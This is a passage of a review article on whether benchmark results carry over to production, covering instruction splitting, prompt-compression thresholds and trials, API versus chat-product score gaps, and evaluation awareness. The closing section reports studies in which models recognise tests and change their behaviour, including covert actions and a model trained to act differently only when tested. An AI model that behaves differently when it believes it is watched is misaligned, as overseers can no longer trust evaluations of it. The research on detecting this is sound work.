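Splitting the tasks roughly doubled the cost. Success rates rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than they varied between repeated runs. To see whether rewording was responsible, Slinko and colleagues also sent the three rewritten parts in one message, but they ran this control only once for each of three models. They did no significance tests either, so the pilot can't rule out a modest change in success rates, though the increase in cost is much clearer.

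The form of an instruction can therefore change one outcome a lot while barely changing another. The single-request benchmark might have given a company a close estimate of success, but a budget based on it would have covered only about half the cost.

Two differences in setup may partly explain why the JetBrains success rates held steady while Li and colleagues measured losses. Each JetBrains request had to make sense by itself, and the agent could inspect the project and run tests before the next one arrived. Li and colleagues' models often began with a vague request and had only the conversation to work from. If this is right, spreading information over turns should do less harm in pipelines where the model can check its work.

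### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could rewrite several hundred past instructions from one deployment, each as a self-contained request in the style of a benchmark. They would then restore the original layout and length, references to earlier outputs, system and user roles, and metadata, first one at a time and then all together. The requested work and the hidden tests would stay the same throughout.

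Each feature needs its own control. Replacing the extra rules with neutral filler of the same length would separate their effect from that of length. For references, one version would paste in the earlier output and another would leave the software to fetch it. Comparing the two would distinguish a failure to retrieve the schema from a failure to use it. For metadata, *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes a suitable audit, which keeps the question fixed while researchers remove a field, point it to the right answer, or point it to a wrong one. A retry count could likewise be correct, incorrect or missing, and a random string could replace the task ID.

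A simple model would separate the effects that preserve a ranking from those that threaten it:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = a_m + b_t + c_f + d_{mf}$$

P is the probability that model m completes task t when the instruction has feature f. The term a is the model's general ability, b is how easy the task is, c is the feature's average effect on all models, and d is its extra effect on model m. If c is large but d is close to zero, scores will change but the models' ranking will not. If d is large, a company has to test candidate models on instructions with that feature.

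The researchers should record cost and reviewers' decisions as well as test results, and run each task several times. They would also need far more tasks than HumanEval has. Suppose, for illustration, that adding a feature changes the result on 15% of tasks. They would then need about 470 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a net loss of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting that one model loses 5 points more than another would take about twice as many.

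## Whether a threshold found on HumanEval holds elsewhere: prompt compression

Companies usually pay for language models by the token, so shortening prompts seems an easy way to save money. Prompt-compression software does this automatically. The retention ratio r is the share of tokens left afterwards, so r = 0.6 means the software removed 40% of the tokens. A company using this software needs a threshold, the lowest r at which the answers are still good enough.

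Johnson proposed a compression threshold for coding tasks based on HumanEval, tested it on MBPP, and later applied it to instructions from a production system. Researchers rarely follow a single threshold from benchmarks to production, so the series is a useful test of transfer, even though some of its results contradict each other.

### The claim from HumanEval

Johnson's early experiments used LLMLingua-2, a small model trained to decide which tokens of a prompt to keep. On HumanEval, code quality held up when r was at least 0.6 and fell off a "cliff" below that. On mathematics problems that need step-by-step reasoning, quality declined gradually.

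Johnson attributes the difference to perplexity, a measure of how surprising a token is to a language model. Compressors tend to delete unsurprising tokens. A Python keyword such as `def` is unusual in ordinary text, so it stays. The 15 in "the farmer has 15 apples" appears where a number is expected, so the compressor may delete it even though the answer depends on it.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. Python syntax tokens had a mean perplexity of 928,636, against 11,697 for ordinary content words, but Johnson measured only 46 syntax tokens, and their standard deviation was about 6.1 million. The standard error of that mean is roughly 900,000, so a few extreme tokens could account for the whole difference.

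A second experiment partly contradicts the explanation. Johnson compressed coding prompts to between 30% and 50% of their length and then put the function signatures back. The pass rate rose from 5.3% to 39.3%, and errors from undefined names fell from 86.1% to 6.1%. Putting the signatures back could help this much only if the compressor had been deleting or damaging them, but according to the explanation, it should keep code syntax.

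### The check on MBPP

Johnson then ran 300 trials on MBPP at each of six ratios.

| Share of prompt kept (r) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials passed | 164 | 128 | 97 | 70 | 34 | 11 |
| Pass rate (%) | 54.7 | 42.7 | 32.3 | 23.3 | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| Share of whole-prompt rate (%) | 100 | 78 | 59 | 43 | 21 | 7 |

The pass rate has no threshold at r = 0.6, because it does not stay roughly level down to that point and then drop. It was already down to 59% of its original level at r = 0.6. It fell 10.3 points between 0.7 and 0.6 and 9.0 points between 0.6 and 0.5, so the decline did not steepen after 0.6.

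Johnson nevertheless writes that these results confirm the threshold hypothesis, citing a statistical test for a trend. That test shows only that pass rates fall as prompts get shorter, which would be true with or without a threshold. Later in the paper, Johnson describes the decline on MBPP as approximately linear. Johnson also claims in the abstract that the threshold generalizes across programming languages, but none of the five experiments in the results section compares languages.

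The direction of the effect transferred from HumanEval to MBPP, but the threshold did not. To keep 95% of the whole-prompt pass rate, a team would need 51.9% on MBPP, and even r = 0.7 falls short (95% confidence interval 37.2% to 48.3%). Any safe cut-off must lie between 0.7 and 1.0, where Johnson tested nothing. Johnson's compression tool uses a target of about 0.65 for code, which is below that range even though it is meant to leave a margin of safety above the cliff.

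The results may disagree partly because they use different measures of quality. In a comparison that controlled for prompt length, code kept a quality score of 0.947 at r = 0.5. At the same ratio, the pass rate was 23.3% on MBPP and 6.2% in the signature experiment before Johnson restored the signatures. A threshold based on one of these measures would be a poor guide to the others.

### Where the task sits in the prompt

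Results in *The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (Johnson, 2026) cast further doubt on the threshold. The study made more than 28,000 calls to models on five benchmarks. The pass rate fell from 26.0% with whole prompts to 1.5% at r = 0.7, well above the ratio where the sharp drop was supposed to begin. Compression also lengthened the average answer from one model, DeepSeek-Chat, from 21 tokens to 798 at r = 0.3.

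Johnson then tried to reproduce the longer answers with ten HumanEval prompts, but the answers got shorter, falling from 123 tokens to 68. In *Compression Method Matters*, Johnson (2026) attributes most of the conflict to the structure of the prompts. About 73% of the trials in the earlier study came from MBPP, and both studies compressed prompts by truncation, which keeps only the first words, up to the target length. Here is one invented task in each benchmark's style, cut to r = 0.3.

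| Style | Whole prompt | What is left at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP, in Johnson's template | Write a Python function to solve this task. Only provide the code. Task: Count the vowels in a string. Code: | Write a Python function to solve |
| HumanEval | `def count_vowels(text: str) -> int: """Return the number of vowels in the given text. >>> count_vowels("banana") 3 """` | `def count_vowels(text: str) -> int:` |

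The shortened MBPP prompt doesn't mention vowels. The shortened HumanEval prompt has lost its description and example, but a programmer could still guess the task from the function's name.

Johnson turns this into a number called instruction survival probability. A prompt of n tokens has several segments, and segment j ends at token b and has a weight w for its importance. The weights add up to 1. Under truncation, a segment counts only if all of it survives:

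$$\Psi(r) = \sum_j w_j \cdot \mathbb{1}\{b_j \le \lfloor rn \rfloor\}$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. An average MBPP prompt in Johnson's study has 30 tokens, so truncating it to r = 0.3 keeps nine. The opening phrase ends at token 8 and survives, but the task ends at token 20 and does not. Johnson gives the opening phrase a weight of 0.15, so Ψ = 0.15. For HumanEval, the signature has a weight of 0.72, and Johnson reports Ψ = 0.72.

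Johnson assumed these weights rather than measuring them, and the HumanEval figure doesn't follow from the formula. Johnson places the end of the signature at token 12, but truncation keeps only nine or ten of the average prompt's 33 tokens. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the signature doesn't survive, so Ψ is 0, lower than for MBPP. Partial credit for nine of the twelve tokens would give a Ψ of about 0.54, which fits the intended idea better.

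DeepSeek's answers did change as the idea predicts. At r = 0.3 they became 56 times as long on MBPP (from 18 to 1,020 tokens) and 5 times as long on HumanEval (from 25 to 131). Most of the long MBPP answers hit the 1,024-token limit, so they might have been longer without it. But Johnson's conclusion that prompt structure matters more than the choice of model fits only DeepSeek. GPT-4o-mini's answers became about 1.7 times as long on both benchmarks, and Mistral-Large's became 4.7 times as long on MBPP and 4.2 times as long on HumanEval.

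The pass rates from the same study are harder to believe.

| Tasks passed (%) | r = 1.0 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, HumanEval | 87 | 85 | 81 | 75 |
| Mistral-Large, HumanEval | 68 | 62 | 50 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, HumanEval | 65 | 52 | 42 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MBPP | 85 | 82 | 78 | 75 |
| Mistral-Large, MBPP | 62 | 54 | 38 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-Chat, MBPP | 56 | 32 | 8 | 2 |

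If truncation to r = 0.3 removes the task from every MBPP prompt, the model receives nearly the same few words each time. GPT-4o-mini couldn't have solved 75% of the problems from those words, so either the prompts kept more than Johnson describes or the reported pass rates are wrong. The standard deviation Johnson reports for DeepSeek's answer length, 98.7 tokens, is also too high. With a limit of 1,024 tokens and a mean of 1,020, it can't exceed about 61.

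The HumanEval rows don't have this problem, and they suggest that the threshold depends on the model and the compressor even on the benchmark where it was found. Under truncation to r = 0.7, GPT-4o-mini kept 98% of its pass rate with the full prompt, Mistral-Large 91% and DeepSeek 80%. The ranking of the three models was much more stable, staying the same at every ratio.

### The production trial

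Johnson and Lee (2026), in *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration*, studied the question in PLEXOR, a system in which AI agents divide up tasks, carry them out and check the results. The agents write the instructions, which can include roles, metadata and references to earlier outputs. HumanEval prompts have none of these. Johnson and Lee registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

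The study randomly assigned 1,199 instructions to six groups, balanced by task type and length. The control group used whole instructions, and three groups kept about 80%, 50% or 20% of the text. The other two had a target of about 50% on average. The adaptive group kept more of the passages with varied characters, and the recency group kept more of the end of the instruction and less of the beginning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each instruction once.

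Only 358 of the calls succeeded, mainly because the account ran out of credit. The table gives average tokens and cost per successful call.

| Arm | Similarity | Change in cost | Cost | Output tokens | Input tokens | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction (control) | – | – | $0.0141 | 916 | 107 | 59 |
| Light, 80% kept | 0.764 | −14.1% | $0.0121 | 788 | 88 | 60 |
| Moderate, 50% kept | 0.724 | −27.9% | $0.0101 | 664 | 61 | 60 |
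| Aggressive, 20% kept | 0.623 | +1.8% | $0.0143 | 946 | 40 | 61 |
| Adaptive | 0.758 | −14.5% | $0.0120 | 786 | 74 | 59 |
| Recency | 0.728 | −23.5% | $0.0108 | 704 | 65 | 59 |

To measure similarity, Johnson and Lee also ran the uncompressed version of each instruction. They converted both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and compared them on a scale where 1 means the closest possible match. They had hoped to find an arm that saved at least 30% with an average similarity of at least 0.85, but none did.

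They recommend moderate compression, with recency as the alternative, because they find that only these two arms offer the best trade-offs between cost and similarity. They define such an arm as one for which no other arm is both cheaper and more similar. The light and adaptive arms also meet this definition, so the trial rules out only aggressive compression.

The threshold hypothesis was that production cut-offs would fall within 0.10 of the benchmark cut-offs. Another paper in Johnson's series had already put the benchmark cut-off for code at 0.55, so the production cut-off should lie between 0.45 and 0.65. The trial tested only one ratio in that range, 0.5, so it can't show where quality starts to fall. Johnson and Lee call the numerical comparison inconclusive.

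Johnson and Lee still see partial support for the threshold because r = 0.5 did better than r = 0.2. This support is weak, since a threshold almost anywhere could produce the same pattern. The benchmark cut-off of 0.55 would also have ruled out r = 0.5, the setting they now recommend, although they mistakenly describe 0.5 as above the cut-off.

### Where the savings came from

A shorter prompt saves money only if the answer doesn't grow too much. Let I and O be the input and output tokens without compression, and let p and q be the prices of an input and an output token. If compression multiplies the length of the answer by e, the saving per call is

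$$S = (1-r)\,I\,p - (e-1)\,O\,q$$

The first term is the money saved on the prompt, and the second is the extra money spent on the answer. Setting S to zero, and writing k for the price ratio q/p, gives the most that the answer can grow before compression loses money:

$$e_{\max} = 1 + \frac{(1-r)\,I}{k\,O}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so k = 5. With 107 input tokens, 916 output tokens and r = 0.5,

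$$e_{\max} = 1 + \frac{0.5 \times 107}{5 \times 916} \approx 1.012$$

The saving disappears if answers grow by more than about 1.2%, or 1.9% at r = 0.2. Answers were 3.3% longer in the aggressive arm than in the control arm, so the aggressive arm cost more despite its much shorter prompts.

By the same arithmetic, about 96% of the saving in the moderate arm came from shorter answers. Answers were 252 tokens shorter than in the control arm, which saved $0.00378 per call. Prompts were 46 tokens shorter, which saved $0.000138. Deleting the prompts entirely would have reduced the cost by only 2.3% if the answers had stayed the same length.

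The reason the answers got shorter therefore matters. Johnson and Lee suggest that moderate compression removes repetition and makes the request clearer, so the model answers more concisely. But compression may instead have removed some of the requirements, so that the model did less work. If the billing instruction lost its sentence about keeping public function names, the answer might well be cheaper, but it could also break other code. The trial results don't show which explanation is right, because nobody checked whether the answers were correct.

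Chance may also explain part of the difference, since each arm had different instructions. Johnson and Lee's test of the aggressive arm implies a standard error of roughly 167 tokens for the difference in answer length between that arm and the control. If the moderate arm varied as much, its 252-token reduction would be only about 1.5 standard errors. The paper reports p < 0.001 for the moderate arm's saving, but that comes from a one-tailed test of whether the saving was above zero. Such comparisons can also be unstable. In an earlier pilot with five calls per arm, light compression raised the cost by 32% and aggressive compression cut it by almost three quarters, both the opposite of the main result.

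Independent evidence also suggests that savings from shorter answers may not carry over. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, removed words such as articles and prepositions from questions in five benchmarks. Prompts shrank by about 15 tokens on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers grew by about 13 and its cost rose by 5.1%. Costs rose by 3.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 15.4% for GPT-5.4, and fell by 2.6% for GPT-4o. Accuracy also fell. The benchmarks, models and compressor all differ from those in the production trial, so both results can be right, but a company can't assume from either that its own answers will get shorter.

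### How much the trial can support

Calls with long instructions failed more often than calls with short ones. Only 6 of the 398 longest instructions produced an answer, compared with 277 of the 400 shortest. Every call for breaking down or executing a task succeeded, as did a quarter of the calls for implementing one, but none of the calls for validation or review did. This suggests that the software worked through the instructions type by type until the money ran out. Similar numbers of calls failed in every arm, so the arms are still comparable. But the results apply mostly to short instructions, averaging 76 tokens compared with 180 in the full set. The trial provides almost no evidence about long instructions, from which compression can remove the most.

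Johnson and Lee built their software to work with LLMLingua-2 as well, but the reported run used simple truncation. The HumanEval threshold came from a compressor that chooses which tokens to delete, so the trial differed in its compressor as well as its tasks, model and measure of quality. Even a precise production threshold, say 0.4, wouldn't have shown whether the HumanEval threshold transferred.

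The instructions came from production, but the trial ran each one outside the pipeline, in a single call with a short generic system prompt. The model's answers didn't go back into the pipeline, so the trial can't show whether a later agent could have used them or whether a reviewer would have accepted them.

Similarity is a poor substitute for this information. Two patches can differ only by a minus sign that makes one wrong, and two correct patches can look very different. When Adeyemi and colleagues told models to answer in a clipped style, 51.9% of all answers from six models were correct even though another model judged that their text no longer matched the meaning of the normal answer.

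The similarity scores also lack a baseline. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, and commercial APIs don't guarantee identical answers even at the most deterministic setting, which the trial used. The light arm's similarity of 0.764 would mean almost no loss if two runs of the same whole instruction typically scored 0.78, but a substantial loss if they typically scored 0.98. Johnson and Lee don't report this comparison, and list the control arm's similarity as 1.000. Running the control instructions a second time would have measured it for less than a dollar.

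The trial's most interesting observation about production text rests on the aggressive arm's 12 longest answers, each more than 1,200 tokens. Johnson and Lee noticed that the instructions that produced them were especially likely to contain lists with missing parts and references to earlier tasks, cut off by compression. Such references could plausibly lengthen answers, since a model that can't tell what "the implementation in task-1234" refers to may try to cover several possibilities. But Johnson and Lee looked for the pattern only after seeing the results, and they don't report how often such references occurred in the other instructions. A company can protect references without waiting for better evidence, for example with the compressor described in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026), which lets users mark parts of a prompt to be left unchanged.

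Johnson works at Plexor Labs, and the instructions came from the researchers' own deployments. Johnson and Lee declare no current financial interest but say that related work may become commercial. Readers of the research programme's funding page, Manifund's *TAAC Cross-Provider Safety Analysis of Prompt Compression in LLM Inference*, can apply for a code to try the compression on a Plexor Labs site. However, the researchers published their data and code and reported that they had missed their main target for cost and similarity. The commercial connection is a reason to want an independent replication, but the lack of a correctness measure is a bigger problem.

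### Compressing a merchant agent's prompts

In *Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents*, Vashisht, Hu and Yang (2026), a team at the delivery company DoorDash, started from their own agent instead of a threshold from a benchmark. The agent helps merchants with tasks such as checking their sales. Its system prompt, tool descriptions and instructions for ten skills totaled 36,336 tokens. An optimizer called GEPA repeatedly rewrote this text after examining the agent's failures, so it could merge and rephrase instructions instead of just deleting words.

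The team built test tasks from production data, and a person reviewed each one. Because live data changes, the test software reproduced the conditions under which the team had recorded each answer, for example by setting the clock back or saving what a tool had returned. When a task required the agent to change something, the software checked the resulting data as well as the agent's description of it.

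Each candidate prompt earned points for correct task results, minus a tiny length penalty that only broke ties. A candidate that broke a mandatory rule scored zero. Without that check, the optimizer could have shortened the prompt by deleting rules that the tasks rarely tested.

Vashisht and colleagues ran the process separately for three models and compared the original and final prompts on 196 tasks that the optimizer had not used, with five attempts at each.

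| Model | Final tokens | Reduction | Change in score, in points out of 100 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33,567 | 7.6% | +11.8 (7.3 to 16.4) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 34,380 | 5.4% | +1.6 (−0.1 to 3.5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35,077 | 3.5% | +0.6 (−0.7 to 2.1) |

These reductions are much smaller than the 40% that the HumanEval threshold would allow, but the evidence that they are safe is much stronger. Based on the intervals, an average loss of even one point is unlikely for any of the three models. The results don't show that 7.6% is the limit, because the team didn't test how quality changes as the prompt gets steadily shorter.

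They also don't show that shortening the prompt made Claude better. GEPA was also correcting the agent's mistakes and used length only to break ties, so most of the 11.8 points may have come from better instructions. Running the same optimizer without the length penalty would help separate the two effects.

One near miss shows why the team needed more than an average score. During the search, GEPA deleted a rule about when to include a store's ID in a request. One check caught the deletion because the agent did worse on the affected skill. A later candidate inherited the deletion but passed that check because the tasks drawn in that round didn't test the rule. A separate check looks for the text of each mandatory rule in the prompt, so it doesn't depend on which tasks are drawn.

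With a long prompt, compression can also save money even if answers get much longer. Suppose the agent's answers averaged 300 tokens (an invented figure) and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, with no discount for reusing a prompt. Cutting 2,769 tokens from the prompt, as the team did for Claude, would then save money unless answers became more than 2.8 times as long. In the PLEXOR trial, answers about 1% longer would have cancelled the saving.

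The DoorDash team evaluated its employer's agent, and its results come from replayed tasks rather than from merchants using the shorter prompts. The team hasn't measured how long the results hold as menus, prices and requests change. But the study measured whether the agent did its job correctly, on tasks drawn from that job, which none of Johnson's studies did for production instructions.

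## Whether the same model behaves the same outside the test setting

The DoorDash team tested its agent on replayed tasks, which are informative only if the agent behaves in a replay as it does with real merchants. Every benchmark relies on a similar assumption. Even if the test questions match real use exactly, a model might answer differently in a live product because the product adds software and settings that the test lacked, or because the model can tell when it is being tested.

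### The same questions through an API and a chat product

Most published scores come from an API, but many people use a chat product, where the provider adds hidden instructions, tools and filters. Wang and colleagues compared APIs with chat products between March and May 2026, using two ChatGPT, three Claude and two Gemini systems.

They sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks through both routes. Six are general tests, which the researchers cut from 28,659 questions to the 858 most informative. The other three cover social bias, expert knowledge and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking. The sycophancy test, AITA, uses pairs of forum posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. In each pair, the poster is right in one version and wrong in the other, and a model fails if it sides with the poster both times. None of the benchmarks tests programming.

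Each system answered every question five times through each route. The researchers turned off memory, personalization and tools, and used a new browser profile for every trial. They couldn't turn off Gemini's web search, so they told Gemini not to search. Their software held each question until both routes were ready and then submitted it to both within seconds, so a model update was unlikely to happen between the two submissions. The same program marked both sets of answers.

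The table gives the average score of the seven systems by each route, and the correlation between their rankings by the two routes.

| Benchmark | API (%) | Chat product (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 98.7 | 97.0 | 0.07 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 94.7 | 93.2 | 0.11 |
| ARC (science exams) | 99.0 | 98.6 | 0.32 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 93.3 | 91.1 | 0.46 |
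| WinoGrande (ambiguous words) | 93.8 | 88.5 | 0.50 |
| AITA (sycophancy) | 79.1 | 67.2 | 0.50 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 94.4 | 93.5 | 0.75 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 92.0 | 89.1 | 0.96 |
| AA-Omniscience (expert knowledge) | 49.9 | 46.0 | 0.96 |

Scores averaged 3.4 points lower in the chat products than through the API (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems scored lower, with drops ranging from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. The chat products were also less consistent. Two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

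A few large drops account for much of the average gap. Without the sycophancy test, on which Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 72.6% to 44.2%, the average gap would be about 2.3 points. GPT 5.4 Thinking fell from 94.0% to 75.0% on WinoGrande, about half of the combined drop on that benchmark. In other cases the API and the chat product scored the same, or the chat product did better, as GPT 5.3 Instant did by 3 points on HellaSwag. Subtracting 3.4 points from a published API score would therefore be a poor way to predict a particular chat product's score.

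Wang and colleagues also say that switching to the chat product can lower scores as much as downgrading a full model version. GPT 5.4 Thinking lost 5.0 points in the switch, as a simple average over the nine benchmarks, while GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by 4.5. But the 4.5 points measure only the size of the difference, and the newer version scored lower on eight of the nine benchmarks. The comparison helps show how large the loss is, but it doesn't show that users lose a generation of progress.

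The rank correlations between API and chat product scores average only 0.52, but the lowest come from benchmarks where the systems nearly tied. On GSM8K, all seven API scores were within about 1.2 points of each other, whereas on AA-Omniscience they ranged from 14% to 63%. Averaging each system's nine scores gives a rank correlation of about 0.93, with only two neighbouring pairs swapping places between the API and the chat product. A single benchmark can still mislead someone choosing a chat product from API scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku by 5.1 points on WinoGrande through the API, but Haiku was slightly ahead in the chat product.

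### Why the two routes might differ

Hidden system prompts, which can run to thousands of words, are an obvious suspect. Wang and colleagues took publicly circulated versions of them and added them to API requests for five systems. Consistency fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the chat products' 94.8%. The average size of the accuracy gap barely changed, going from 6.5 to 6.4 points. (The detailed results imply smaller averages, of about 3.8 and 4.2 points, but they show no improvement either.)

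Adding the prompt changed some individual scores a lot, though not always towards the chat product's score. GPT 5.3 Instant fell from 88.3% to 63.0% on HellaSwag with the added prompt, while its chat product scored 91.3%. The circulated prompts may be incomplete or out of date, so the experiment doesn't rule out the real prompts as a cause.

The researchers also varied the settings for randomness and amount of reasoning on four models. Changing the randomness setting had no significant effect on accuracy in any of eight comparisons, and changing the amount of reasoning had a significant effect in only one of eight. But they ran these checks only on BBQ and HellaSwag, where the average gaps were about 2 points and 1 point, so these settings could still have contributed to the much larger drops on WinoGrande and the sycophancy test.

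The study's main limit is that nobody outside the providers can confirm that both routes led to the same model. Wang and colleagues matched them by name and documentation, but providers don't generally disclose which exact version writes a chat reply. If a chat product used a different variant, part of the gap would come from the difference between models. This possibility makes the gap much harder to explain, but it matters less to a buyer, who would still get a product that did worse than the score published under its name.

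Turning off the tools made the comparison fairer but less like ordinary use. A chat product that can search the web might well beat the bare API on factual questions, so the gap is not an estimate of what users lose. The main text describes a new chat for every question, but an appendix describes running the social-bias questions one after another in a single session. Using a single session probably made little difference, because separate chats gave nearly the same scores for the two systems the researchers rechecked.

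The billing company from the earlier examples uses its model through the API, so this gap doesn't apply to it. The company's own system prompt and harness replace the provider's additions, and could have a larger or smaller effect than those additions would.

### How researchers measure awareness of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell an evaluation from real use. Researchers can study it by asking the model to classify transcripts, looking for remarks about testing in its reasoning and replies, or intervening to see whether its behaviour changes.

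For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to classify each as a test or not. The best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Even the best model did worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

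Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues then tested 12 models, most of them newer, on 746 transcripts. For each transcript τ, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether a user or a grader was likely to receive the output. With K questions, the score was

$$P(\text{eval})(\tau) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

where v is 1 if the answer pointed to an evaluation and 0 if it pointed to real use. AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. The transcripts differ from Needham and colleagues', so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 doesn't measure progress.

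These scores are easy to distort. All the models rated real conversations as more realistic when Claude had written the replies, and which model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Using the same set of questions for every model lowered some AUCs by up to 0.08. A difference of a few hundredths between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is more aware than the other.

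Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues assume that models answer honestly and treat their results as an upper bound, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted.

Evaluators look for spontaneous remarks to learn whether models notice a test without being asked about it. Under the scoring guide in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), a model gets 10 out of 10 if, without being told, it states that it is in a test and explains how it knows. Developers report how often models make such remarks in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, the rate in Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training.

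A rate like this is easier to interpret next to the rate in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the two for a new model called Beam. In most of the safety data, Beam mentioned testing about as often as it did on deployment prompts. The exception was a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. Beam sometimes remarked on these attempts, which may be a good thing. Beam's developers caution that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

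Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared what six open models said with what went on inside them. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. For each prompt they recorded the activations **a**, the numbers that a model computes as it processes text. The average difference within the pairs gives a direction:

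$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(\mathbf{a}(\text{user}_i) - \mathbf{a}(\text{evaluator}_i)\right)$$

The distance of a new prompt's activations along **v** measures how strongly the model represents the prompt as real use. At the best stage of processing, this measure separated real conversations from honesty-test questions with an AUC above 0.7 for all six models. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies to the honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the measure barely predicted which replies showed any (the rank correlation was never stronger than 0.19).

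With so few positive cases, a weak correlation isn't surprising. The real conversations and the honesty test also differ in style and topic, which may account for some of the separation. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model is unaware of being tested just because it doesn't mention it. Larger models may also be more aware of being tested, since *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger detection in them.

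### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognizing a test distorts a score only if the model then acts differently. Suppose it recognizes a share q of test items as tests, mistakes a share m of real tasks for tests, and changes its success rate by δ whenever it believes it is in a test. The benchmark then misstates its success rate in use by

$$(q - m)\,\delta$$

With q = 99%, m = 5% and δ = 2 points, the error is about 1.9 points. If δ = 0, there is no error, however obvious the test is. The error can change how models rank only if it differs between them.

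Interventions give the best evidence that δ is sometimes not zero. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. Abdelnabi and Salem changed the strength of models' internal signal of being in a test, and safety-related behaviour shifted by different amounts and in different directions depending on the model. Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed remarks about testing in a model's reasoning, which changed how often the model took covert actions. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) concludes that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

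In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code only during tests. They then changed its activations to make it act during tests as if it were in use. This shows that the technique can work, but not how often such differences arise in ordinary models, because the researchers trained this one to behave differently.

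*StealthEval* describes a way to rewrite test-like prompts so that they look like real use, then compare the model's answers to both versions. But rewriting may also make a task clearer or harder, which could also change the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that how well an open model detects tests can differ substantially from how much its behavior changes in them, so a detection score can't replace a measurement of δ.

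Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned testing so often that the evaluator distrusted the results. A forum post by Ivanov identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Claude Opus 4.6. Declining was reasonable, but we still don't know how the model would have behaved in use.

There is strong evidence that current models can recognize many tests. There is moderate evidence that recognition changes their behavior on safety tests, where the effect depends on the model, and little evidence that it does so on tests of ability such as HumanEval. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to classify transcripts of its own work, labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from each group of conventional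 tests as evaluations. The tests included SWE-Bench, which covers coding, and AIME, a mathematics exam. The model mostly relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named `solution.py`. HumanEval's docstring exercises would probably be just as easy to spot, but these studies did not measure whether spotting them makes a model write better or worse code.

### Replaying production conversations

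*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* discusses making tests more like deployment as one remedy. Drawing tests from real conversations helps, but the results also depend on how developers pick the conversations. For the GPT-5.1 system card of November 2025, OpenAI used a benchmark built from production cases that its existing models had handled badly, and warned that the error rates did not represent average traffic. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card reports results from the same kind of test under the name Challenging Prompts. Developers can use such a test to track progress on difficult cases, but not to estimate how often ordinary users will run into them.

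In late 2025, researchers at OpenAI had also begun replaying ordinary conversations with new models. Williams and colleagues tested a full version of this method on models in the GPT-5 series. They randomly sampled conversations with the current model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another language model then checked the replies for specific kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of replies with a given problem to forecast how often it would occur after the new model's release, and later ran the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate the forecasts were. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

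Models could hardly tell replayed conversations from real ones. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. It also reasoned about oversight at a similar rate in both. That rate was 0.12% in real conversations, compared with 62% to 76% of samples in conventional alignment tests.

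### How accurate the forecasts were

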